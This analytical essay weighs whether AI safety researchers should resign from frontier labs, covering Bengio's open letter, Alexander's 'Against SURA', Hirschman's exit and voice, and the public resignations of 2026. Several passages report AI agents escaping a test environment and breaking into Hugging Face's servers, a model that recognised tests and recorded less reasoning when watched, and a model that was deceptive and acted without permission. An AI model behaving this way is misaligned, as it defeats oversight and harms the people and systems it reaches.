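Most of the eight resigned, but OpenAI reportedly fired two for allegedly leaking information. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and within days the company closed their team, saying it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts".

The departures continued over the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until April, estimated in August that about 16 people remained of the roughly 30 who had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most economically valuable work. His estimate implies a fall of nearly half, as in the example above. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) quotes him as saying that nobody had coordinated the exits and that people were "individually giving up". The count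 is one former employee's estimate, made four months after he left, and it excludes staff who worked on the safety of existing products.

Leike and the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman both left to do safety research at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*, so their skills stayed in the field. They may have been more useful at Anthropic if it was the more careful company, but they could no longer object to OpenAI's plans from within.

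### OpenAI's safety staff and practice since then

Nobody seems to have repeated Kokotajlo's count, so the evidence about OpenAI's later staffing is piecemeal. Kokotajlo said that some former members of the Superalignment team had joined other teams where they could continue similar projects. In February 2026, OpenAI also recruited a safety specialist from Anthropic as its new head of preparedness, the person in charge of its work on severe risks, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #154*.

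A month later the AI researcher David Krueger said that the people left at OpenAI "are not the ones who are worried about safety" (quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI #161 Part 2*). That was too sweeping, since Mikita Balesni, who was still a researcher at OpenAI in September 2026, wrote publicly that month that AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans. A colleague, Tomek Korbak, wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. The next month OpenAI fired both of them and a third researcher, Jasmine Wang, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*.

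OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why they were fired. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, which investigated the break-in. In posts reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026), he says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor AI agents' reasoning. Balesni says the company told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies leaking anything.

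OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company wasn't more specific, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, firing people who are worried about safety lowers their share of the staff, just as resignations do. Wang fears the firings will also silence people who stay.

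Korbak worried that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI later announced it would let at least some outside evaluators work inside the company, which is some evidence against Korbak's worry.

OpenAI's recent decisions about its models are just as mixed. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, describes how OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that a new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. But the researchers who tested Astra found that it could recognise a test about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told somebody was reading it. They told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. Later OpenAI cancelled the release of another version, Astra 6.1, because it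 was unreliable and frequently ignored instructions.

### Whether the departures caused a decline

The people who left in 2024 said that the decline began before their departures. Leike said that his team had been "struggling for compute" despite the company's promise to provide it, and that he had disagreed with its leaders about priorities for quite some time. Kokotajlo said that his worries about the culture began before the attempt to remove Altman. After it failed, three board members who focused on AGI safety lost their seats, and he saw no way to reverse the decline. Both men had a grievance, but their accounts agree on the order of events.

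The departures then seem to have done further damage. OpenAI closed the Superalignment team only after both of its leaders had resigned, and closing it might have been harder if they had still been there to argue. When a company neglects safety, some of the people who object can leave, and the company then meets less resistance to further neglect.

The departures are harder to blame for OpenAI's later changes. In 2025 OpenAI revised its safety rules to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. Having fewer objectors on staff could explain this revision. But Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause even if competitors did not, although it had kept more of its staff than OpenAI and had hired some of OpenAI's best-known safety researchers. Competition might therefore have weakened OpenAI's commitments even if more of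 the people worried about safety had stayed.

### Bengio's call to leave

In October 2026, Bengio, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, published an open letter calling for safety-minded staff to resign. He addressed it to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work".

He concedes that there are real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, and he says he isn't judging those who do. But he argues that safety work at the companies isn't slowing the race enough. He also rejects two common justifications for staying in the race, that otherwise China would win or a less moral American company would. He thinks no company and neither country is ready to build advanced AI safely, so it doesn't much matter which of them wins.

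Bengio cites his own career as evidence of how people deceive themselves. Until ChatGPT changed his mind, he had for years played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face that his life's work might do harm, and had told himself that others would fix any problems in time. He also quotes Coxon on former colleagues who accept the race as inevitable and try only to make their own part of it as safe as possible.

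Even if safety staff don't slow the race enough, they may slow it a little or make the resulting models less dangerous, and the company would lose that contribution if they left. To show that a safety researcher should leave, Bengio would also have to show that the person would achieve more elsewhere.

The alternative he offers is LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that he founded in 2025 to build AI that won't scheme against people. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it, and he says it lacks time and staff. He therefore has an interest in persuading researchers to resign, though he isn't asking them to give up AI altogether. LawZero also develops AI, so moving there could still add to risk if its methods helped others build more capable systems. OpenAI also began as a non-profit that promised to benefit humanity. LawZero has no shareholders, which removes one source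 of pressure, but it would still need enormous amounts of computing power to match the leading companies.

### Safety work that helps to sell models

Bengio says that safety work sometimes conflicts with a company's main goal of releasing its next model. Some critics make a different and stronger claim, that safety researchers worsen the race because customers buy more from a company whose models behave well.

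There is some truth in the stronger claim. Goldman notes that people working on AGI safety devised some of the most effective ways of controlling today's language models, such as stopping them from producing racist language or malware. A chatbot that produced either would be much harder to sell. A reputation for safety also helps a company recruit. In a December 2026 essay, Dario Amodei wrote that many of Anthropic's recruits had joined because of some responsible practice, and that such practices sometimes attract customers too. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates cite these practices to fit in at Anthropic. Still, if even some candidates mean it, Anthropic's safety work attracts capabilities researchers who might otherwise have been harder to hire.

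If a year of someone's safety work prevents 1 unit of harm but causes 0.4 units by speeding up sales and research, it still prevents 0.6 units on balance. The critics are right about that person only if the work causes more harm than it prevents. That is probably true of some people and not others, because "safety work" covers such different jobs.

A company also has commercial reasons to replace some of its safety staff but not others. Customers want an agent that follows instructions, so the company will quickly replace a researcher who works on that. OpenAI gave up a launch over that problem. The company has much less reason to replace a researcher whose tests mainly produce arguments for delay. In the slowdown formula, the unreplaced share is small for safety work that helps sales and large for safety work that hinders them. If both kinds of researcher leave at the same rate, the company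 will therefore lose more of the work that its rivals and shareholders would never have asked for.

### Scott Alexander's case against quitting

Later that October Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published an essay called "Against SURA". SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz quotes the three demands that Alexander attributes to its supporters:

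- AI companies that take the danger seriously should stop by themselves, even if they expect others to race on.
- Employees who take it seriously should quit, whatever their role and however their company compares with its competitors.
- Countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress alone, even if other countries continue.

Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A, but he thinks it probably won't happen. He thinks many of the futures in which humanity survives depend on a fallback, Plan C. In Vitalik Buterin's summary (*Contra Scott on SURA*, 2026), the companies most concerned about safety would first get as far ahead of the others as they could. When AI was about to become dangerously powerful, they would pause together and focus on making one system safe. They would release it just before the less careful companies caught up.

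This plan needs a careful company with a lead, and people inside it who insist on using that lead for safety. Alexander fears that SURA would deprive the plan of both. He made a related argument in July in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. He wanted a big company to campaign for a slowdown, work out how one might operate and develop ways to verify it. He preferred this to a company "stopping unilaterally and removing themselves from relevance".

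An appeal to conscience also draws the largest share of staff away from the companies where concern about safety is most common. Suppose 40 percent of one developer's staff and 5 percent of another's are strongly concerned about safety, and one in five of those people at each company quits in response. The first developer loses 8 percent of its staff and the second loses 1 percent.

However, the effect on the lead is probably small. Suppose a careful developer is six months ahead and would spend half of that time, 90 days, making its most dangerous model safe. By the earlier estimates, losing 5 percent of its staff would shorten its lead by about four days in a year, leaving two fewer days for safety work. If managers then faced fewer objections and spent only 45 percent of the lead on safety, the company would lose another nine days of safety work. In this example, Alexander has more reason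 to worry about how the departures change opinion inside the company than about the loss of skill.

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker supports Alexander. In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), he argues that precautions such as extra monitoring and delays are expensive, so only a company that is ahead of its rivals and has some market power can afford them. If the leaders stopped, he argues, the companies behind them would catch up and take greater risks. Mechanize, a company that was hiring software engineers, sponsored the post, though Decker says this didn't affect his views.

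### Replies to Alexander

Mowshowitz agrees that Plan A may well fail and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He also agrees that if everyone followed SURA completely, it would ruin Plan C. But he thinks the effect of a few more resignations is much less clear, and on balance he expects reasonable versions of SURA to help both plans. This fits the arithmetic above. A few departures would hardly change a company's lead, but losing most of its concerned staff would leave nobody to carry out the plan.

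Mowshowitz thinks that even if today's methods could in principle make a superintelligence safe, the companies would very likely fail because of the current quality of work inside them. Alexander puts the overall risk of catastrophe at 25 percent and thinks a really good version of Plan C would succeed more than 90 percent of the time. In an exchange with Alexander that Mowshowitz reproduces, Oliver Habryka calls it "extremely wild" to expect a single company to solve the problem with a lead of six to 12 months.

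In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving accuses Alexander of attacking a weak version of the opposing view. He proposes that a company unilaterally stop its capabilities research, try to get others to join, and resume training if they don't. During the pause, the company would move its researchers to safety and product work. Unlike mass resignations, this would keep the concerned staff together. A company can also restart a training run more easily than it can win back people who left in protest. But only managers can order such a pause, so the proposal does little for employees whose managers refuse.

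Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds. He long admired Alexander for arguing that people should prefer methods that work better for those who are right, such as reasoned debate, over methods that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Buterin thinks racing to build the most powerful AI is like violence in this respect, because every competitor can tell itself that it is the good side and needs a lead. He thinks Plan C has a gentler tone than the openly nationalistic case for racing but amounts to the same thing in practice. He claims only medium confidence in his argument.

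Alexander answered that his first two choices are a pause by everyone and a pause among the careful companies, but that the better side has no reason to surrender if it can't get either. He compared SURA to asking good people to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil, or asking one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace (2026) offers his own comparisons in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. In one, drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government should reward the second group or arrest it too.

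The analogies differ over whether the better side's victory is itself dangerous. A Ukrainian victory wouldn't threaten humanity, but Pace thinks a careful company's superintelligence might. Invented probabilities can illustrate how much this difference matters. Suppose the careful developer has a 70 percent chance of building superintelligence first, and a wave of resignations cuts this to 65 percent. Suppose also that a worldwide pause would remove the danger entirely, but would have no chance of happening without the resignations.

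| Risk of catastrophe if the careful developer is first | Risk if a careless one is first | Total risk before the resignations | Total risk after them, without a pause | Chance of a pause needed to make up for the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 22% | 24% | about 8% |
| 40% | 50% | 43% | 43.5% | about 1% |

In the first row, the resignations do more harm than good unless they create a considerable chance of a pause. In the second, even a slight chance is enough to outweigh the harm. People who trust the careful developer should therefore worry much more about resignations there than people who think any superintelligence built in a race would probably be a disaster. Alexander and his critics disagree partly about which of these views is right, and counting resignations can't settle that.

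### How much influence insiders have

Alexander's argument also assumes that concerned employees can change what their company does. There are reasons to think that they overestimate this.

An employee who objects to a plan and sees it change may take credit without knowing whether managers would have changed it anyway. OpenAI's safety researchers could count the cancellation of Astra 6.1 as a victory, but few customers would have wanted a model that ignored instructions. Staying also has personal rewards, which tempt people to believe it does good. Kokotajlo gave up shares in OpenAI so that he could criticise the company after he left. He later thought he had probably made a positive difference there, but regretted not leaving sooner.

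Colleagues shape an employee's judgement too. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the majority and its incentives determine which views seem reasonable inside a company, so it's no surprise when companies conclude that their own victory would be good for humanity. This gets worse when worried employees leave, because each departure moves the average opinion further from theirs and makes the next worried person seem more eccentric.

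On the other hand, insiders sometimes get results. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, calls it the most important open letter in years, but notes that it was a request to prepare for a slowdown, so people could sign without thinking it was time for one. The companies gave up little by endorsing it, so the letter is better evidence that many concerned people still worked at the companies than that they could make those companies give up much.

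Outsiders are limited because they depend on people inside. METR's investigators could reveal the scale of the break-in at Hugging Face partly because Korbak and others helped them understand what had happened. If all such people resigned, outside testers would have to rely on staff who cared less about the answers, or on whatever the company chose to publish. Former employees know a great deal at first, but their knowledge goes out of date as the company trains new models.

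### Whether the answer depends on the job

Alexander's definition of SURA doesn't distinguish between roles, but the arguments apply very differently to capabilities researchers, safety researchers and policy staff.

Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google in 2026 because his team was designing chips to make AI much faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast (Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*). Bengio's advice best suits someone like O'Callahan, because the company loses capabilities work and his main contribution was to a project he considered harmful. Alexander's objection has some force only if Google is among the companies that would use a lead to work on safety. Even then, a worried engineer with no say over releases has little influence on that decision.

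The case is harder for a capabilities researcher at the most careful developer. Alexander would want this person to stay, both to maintain the company's lead and to support colleagues who want to use it well. But a researcher who stays for that reason spends most of the working week making AI more capable, before anyone knows whether the company will ever pause. If it doesn't, the researcher has only helped to speed up the race. Buterin's criticism of Plan C therefore applies more strongly to this person than to a safety researcher at the same company.

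Whether a safety researcher makes AI safer by leaving a company depends heavily on whether managers act on what the researcher finds. Suppose a researcher finds ten serious problems a year and the company fixes two of them. If the company would still make half of those fixes after the researcher resigned, it loses one fix a year. At an outside testing organisation, the same researcher would have less access and might find only four problems, but get two of them fixed by publishing the results. If the organisation would otherwise have hired someone who got a fifth as many fixed, the move adds 1.6 fixes a year there, so leaving is better. But if the company had been fixing five of the ten problems, it would lose 2.5 fixes a year, and the researcher should have stayed.

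Bengio's concession about information concerns how many problems an insider finds, while Leike's complaints concern how many the company fixes. OpenAI's record with Astra suggests that the company fixed some problems but could not be relied on to fix many. Based on the figures, the case for leaving is also weaker if the person is one of the last members of a team, because the company may then close the team instead of hiring a successor.

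Policy staff write a company's safety rules and its proposals to governments. Companies can easily replace them, since many people know how to lobby, but the replacement may argue for something quite different. Anthropic, for example, drafted a federal AI law. Wiblin explains in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that under this draft, the government could have halted the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to one federal court. The government would also have had to prove that nothing less restrictive would work, and any order would have expired after 45 days. A concerned employee who got the 45-day limit changed might have prevented more harm than a year of technical research.

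That is a good reason for policy staff to stay while they have a real part in the drafting, but a bad one once their main job is to defend positions that others have chosen. Kokotajlo complained that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained more influence over which research on the risks of AGI the company considered fit to publish. After he left, he and William Saunders, a former member of the Superalignment team, wrote to a Californian senator that OpenAI's objections to a proposed safety law did not seem to be in good faith. Neither could easily have done that as an employee, but by then they no longer had any say in the company's objections.

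## Departures as pressure on companies and as public warning

Kokotajlo gave up his influence inside OpenAI and gained the freedom to criticise it. Albert Hirschman analysed this kind of exchange in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm, a party or a state gets worse, people can leave (exit) or stay and object (voice), and each choice affects how well the other works.

### How exit and voice affect each other

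Hirschman asked why Nigeria's railways didn't improve after lorries took much of their trade, even over long distances. He concluded that the customers who had switched to lorries were the ones who would otherwise have complained most. The railways could rely on public money, so the lost fares put little pressure on managers, and few demanding customers remained to complain. Declining state schools suffer in the same way when the parents who care most about education move their children to private ones. A rich AI developer that can fill its vacancies is in a similar position to the railways.

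But managers also have more reason to listen to an objection from someone who might leave. Hirschman thought this was true whether people threatened to leave or everyone simply understood that they could. The threat works best when the company wants to keep the person and could do so by changing course. If the person has already decided to leave, managers have no reason to give way.

A quiet departure has much less effect. The company loses some labour, but its managers may never learn why the researcher left, and they may even be pleased to lose a critic. Hirschman noted that rulers in Latin America had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile.

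Someone who resigns in public gives up a say inside the company for a larger audience outside it. Hirschman explained that people might want to keep objecting after they leave an organization if what it does still affects them. An official who resigns over a war still lives in the country fighting it, whereas a driver who switches to another make of car no longer suffers from the old one's faults. Like the official, a researcher who leaves an AI company is still exposed to whatever it builds.

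Researchers who stay and object can become easy to ignore. Hirschman described how officials who opposed the Vietnam War from inside Lyndon Johnson's administration became accepted as its in-house doubters. Their colleagues could feel that they had heard the other side, and because everyone knew what the doubters would say, their objections were easy to discount. Tomek Korbak may have had a similar role at OpenAI. He said he was glad to be allowed to criticise the company, but it fired him less than three weeks later.

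### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Many employees learned of it only in early 2018. About 4,000 of them, roughly 5 percent of the staff, signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it wouldn't renew the contract when it expired the following March. A week later it published a set of principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms, but allowed other military work.

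Staff pressure very probably caused this decision. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, reportedly told employees the backlash had been terrible for the company. In October Google also withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said the work might conflict with its new principles, but also that it lacked some of the necessary security certifications.

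The threatened resignations could have cost Google a lot compared with what it would have lost by dropping the Maven contract. Managers had told staff that the contract was worth $9 million, although growth to $250 million a year was discussed in internal emails. If one in 50 of the 4,000 signatories had resigned, and each had cost $500,000 to replace, keeping the contract would have cost Google $40 million, more than the contract was worth at first but much less than it might have become.

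If those 80 people had quietly left beforehand, and only one in 200 of the other 3,920 had been willing to resign, the threat would have shrunk to about $10 million. This illustrates Hirschman's point about the railways. It also shows a drawback of Yoshua Bengio's call for safety-minded staff to resign, since people who have already left can't threaten to leave.

Google's restraint lasted several years. In 2021 it won a share of a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government, and in 2022 a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. When employees occupied offices in 2024 to protest against the Israeli contract, Google fired about 50 people. In February 2025 it dropped its June 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance. It later made the Pentagon deal that Alex Turner resigned over.

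By then the contracts were much larger. The staff also had less bargaining power, because Google had laid off 12,000 people in 2023 and had shown that it would fire protesters. The protest had kept Google out of some military work for a time, but the Pentagon continued Project Maven with other contractors, including the data company Palantir.

OpenAI had a smaller dispute of this kind in 2026, when Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics work, resigned over its own deal with the Pentagon. According to Gizmodo, Altman had acknowledged that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He said this before she left, so her resignation can't have caused the admission.

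### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

OpenAI's staff used the threat of leaving for a very different purpose, to demand Altman's return. The board had dismissed him in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The employees who signed the letter making this demand warned that they might move to Microsoft, which had promised jobs to all of them. Fortune (2025) attributes his return, five days after the dismissal, to pressure from employees and investors.

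The employees' threat to leave was very credible. OpenAI couldn't have replaced 95 percent of its staff, and the signatories risked little because Microsoft was offering them similar work. They also had money at stake, since the crisis endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion.

The threat was powerful because the staff could move to Microsoft so easily, but carrying it out would have done very little to slow AI research and almost nothing for safety. In the slowdown formula, OpenAI's unreplaced share would have been close to 1, but displacement would have cancelled most of the slowdown, because nearly all of the staff would have continued the same work at Microsoft.

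Signing the letter did not mean opposing safety. The board had not publicly accused Altman of any particular danger, and an employee who worried about AI could still think the board had handled his dismissal badly. But the board members who lost their seats afterwards included those most focused on safety, so pressure from staff weakened the people who were supposed to restrain the company.

Employees who leave together, or threaten to, can therefore end a contract or overturn a board's decision, sometimes within days. They can do this for any goal that many hard-to-replace people share. If a tenth of a company's staff are strongly concerned about safety, the other nine tenths can threaten a much larger departure for a different goal.

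### Public resignations in 2026

Someone who resigns alone has to rely on publicity. Zoë Hitzig, the OpenAI researcher who left in February over advertising in ChatGPT, made an argument about incentives to the general public in an essay in *The New York Times*. She revealed little that was secret, since the company had already announced the ads. Scripps News quotes her describing ChatGPT's stored conversations as an "archive of human candor". She also feared that OpenAI might already be designing ChatGPT to keep people talking.

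OpenAI says it will label advertisements and won't let them affect ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig doubted that the company would keep these pledges, because advertising would give it strong reasons to break them (Tech Brew, 2026). The rollout had begun by the time she resigned, so her resignation couldn't prevent it, but her warning may make a broken pledge easier to notice.

In the same week, Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left with plans to study poetry. In a letter, he warned that the world was in peril and hinted at a gap between the company's values and its actions, but the warning was too general to give managers anything specific to answer or change.

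Jacob Coxon reached far more people. He announced his resignation on X on Tuesday, 8 September (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). The post had more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). X counts a view each time a post appears on a user's screen, so the post had fewer readers than views.

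Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May because he thought Anthropic was more open about safety. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and before he left Anthropic, he took his concerns to its managers. He also considered a safety job there, but decided that even this would make him complicit in the AI race.

He had worked on pretraining for three years. He said that people building AI sincerely thought it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that colleagues had begun to use words like "crunchtime" and "endgame", according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. He revealed no hidden incident or technical secret. Anthropic didn't immediately comment, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often warned of similar dangers, so the fear would have been hard for the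 company to dismiss.

Researchers who left earlier had given similar warnings. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this time, senior people who still worked at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligence's aims in line with human ones. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that the company's more senior employees were more worried. Coxon's former colleagues were harder to dismiss than one unhappy researcher because they had jobs to lose.

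Zvi Mowshowitz, on thezvi, calls Coxon the "tipping point" of a preference cascade, in which people voice an opinion they had kept to themselves once they see others doing so. The account of at least one person, Joe Benton, supports this. He had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier and meant to explain why at some point. He says in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), published on 11 September, that Coxon's resignation made him want to say more right away.

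Benton reported that many of his former colleagues were terrified of the systems they were building. He also thought that Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face break-in partly through luck. He was more specific than Coxon about what should change:

- Companies should disclose how fast their models are improving and how close they are to recursive self-improvement.
- They should face stricter rules on reporting accidents and near misses.
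- Their safety plans should meet minimum standards, and independent assessors should check that they follow them.

Benton's audience was probably much smaller than Coxon's, though his post made the news as far away as India. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) reports no reply from Anthropic. Benton was joining METR, where he could also work on the independent checks he was demanding.

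David Robinson, who had led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, resigned about three weeks later. In an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he described a culture of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when something goes wrong. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with several layers of protection against human error.

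Robinson's most useful disclosure was that in three and a half years at OpenAI he had never, as far as he knew, met a colleague with experience of making aeroplanes fly safely or keeping reactors from melting down. An outsider couldn't easily have found this out, and the company could fix it by hiring people with that experience. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct". According to Mowshowitz, Robinson worries less about extinction than about ordinary accidents, which may have helped him persuade people who find talk of extinction far-fetched.

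Robinson also spoke on *The Ezra Klein Show*, a *New York Times* podcast, and on public radio (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down (The Indian Express, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*). It also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring (Mint, *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*). Those measures may help, but they don't add the engineers Robinson found were missing.

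### Decisions that followed the resignations

Several decisions by companies and governments came soon after Coxon's post. Each also has another possible cause.

| Decision in 2026 | Days after Coxon's post | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI calls for mandatory national safety rules, 9 September | 1 | Policy work that began earlier |
| A bill from three US senators, reported on 12 September | 4 at most | A long dispute over federal AI rules |
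| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | 20 | Poor results in safety tests |
| Report of an FTC inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, 30 September | 22 | Break-ins by AI agents |
| New York City Council hearing on AI, 5 October | 27 | The city's existing plans to regulate AI |

OpenAI's call for rules included proposals on independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting. The company is unlikely to have drafted these proposals in a day, but the attention Coxon attracted may have affected when it published them.

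The News International credits Coxon with uniting the Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar behind a bill that would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block models that pose a catastrophic risk. But the newspaper names no senator who gave the resignation as a reason, and senators from opposing parties seldom agree on a bill within four days. It also reports that more than 150 AI bills came before one recent Congress and none became law, so a new bill is at best a small result.

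The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is a more promising case, because OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model had failed its tests. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy but fell short on staying within its instructions and telling users what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

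Robinson's essay appeared five days after the decision, so it can't have influenced it, but Coxon's resignation could have. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra by the time Nolan wrote about Coxon, even though outside testers couldn't determine whether the model was safe. After three weeks of bad publicity, it held back the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, as we would expect if public pressure had made the company more cautious. But GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests, so the company may have applied the same standard to a worse model.

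To tell these explanations apart, we would need access to OpenAI's internal discussions, or a comparison of its decisions on two models with similar test results, one from before the resignations and one from after. Without either, the test results are the better explanation. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

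By 9 September, before Coxon left, OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated what their agents had done. Nolan links these pauses partly to growing concern among researchers, including the concern expressed in the July letter from employees of several developers. The people who signed the letter had kept their jobs, so any effect their concern had did not depend on their resigning.

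Amodei's position is also hard to attribute to the resignations. In September he called for an industry-wide slowdown and said Anthropic would let outside evaluators such as METR verify that it was keeping its safety commitments, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. This is close to what Benton had asked for. But Amodei and other leaders had warned about the pace of AI before, and the break-ins by AI agents gave them a new reason to do so.

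The New York hearing has the clearest link to the departures. Coxon testified at the request of the council's speaker, Julie Menin, who had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward. Turner and Kokotajlo also testified. Cattan and Nahmias (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to testify at NYC hearing on AI*, report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to attend only after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. SpaceX's AI unit didn't respond, and the council issued a subpoena. Lawmakers could then compare the companies' answers with the accounts of people who had worked for them. Gioino (2026), in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*, reports that none of the four companies that appeared could say how big the risk was.

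The council was considering a "kill switch" for rogue systems, outside checks before some systems go into use, and a right for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that Coxon told the council a kill switch might help in the short term but that the leading developers needed to slow down. A city can't easily impose a slowdown on companies in California, so his testimony may matter more if other governments copy the council, as Menin hopes.

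In an older case, a departure had a traceable effect. Until 2024 OpenAI made departing employees promise never to criticise the company, or else lose the shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign and told a journalist, who published the story in May 2024. Within about a week OpenAI said it wouldn't enforce the promises and released former employees from them. Kokotajlo had exposed a specific, embarrassing rule that the company could easily drop. Slowing the development of its next model would have been a much greater sacrifice and harder for anyone to verify.

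### Why companies might fear losing recruits

Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours thinks public pressure has achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort put into it. He wants employees to object loudly and sometimes to resign and speak out, with help from journalists and independent experts. He says companies respond because many of their people want to do the right thing, and because managers fear that staff will decide they work for "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. He also says AI is moving so fast that there often won't be time to wait for a law.

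Anthropic's draft federal AI law supports part of his case. After heavy criticism, the company said it would rewrite the section that overrides state laws, so that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches. It hasn't offered to let states halt dangerous training, which Wiblin considers the most important power. Public criticism led to a partial concession without anyone having to resign over the draft.

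It is harder to establish whether fear of losing recruits drives such concessions. Facebook kept growing after 2018 despite its reported trouble with recruitment, and a developer can often solve that problem by offering more money. The fear is most reasonable at a company that attracts people through its reputation for safety. Amodei says many of Anthropic's recruits joined partly for that reason, so a resignation like Coxon's could put off some of the people it wants to hire. A company whose recruits never cared about safety has less to lose, so this pressure may be strongest on the developers that are already the most careful and weakest on those that ignore a council's invitation.

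### Limits on the pressure

Money makes many threats to resign less believable. AI companies pay staff partly in shares that vest, meaning that employees can keep them only after working for a set time. If a researcher has $2 million of shares vesting in two months, managers can assume that the person will probably stay at least that long. The few who give up the money are more convincing because nobody can easily accuse them of resigning for profit. Rai reports that Coxon left about two months before his Anthropic shares were due to vest.

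Anthropic's flotation in November may weaken this hold on its staff. Once employees can sell their vested shares, some will be rich enough to leave whenever they like. But wealth also makes it easier to leave quietly, which puts little pressure on anyone.

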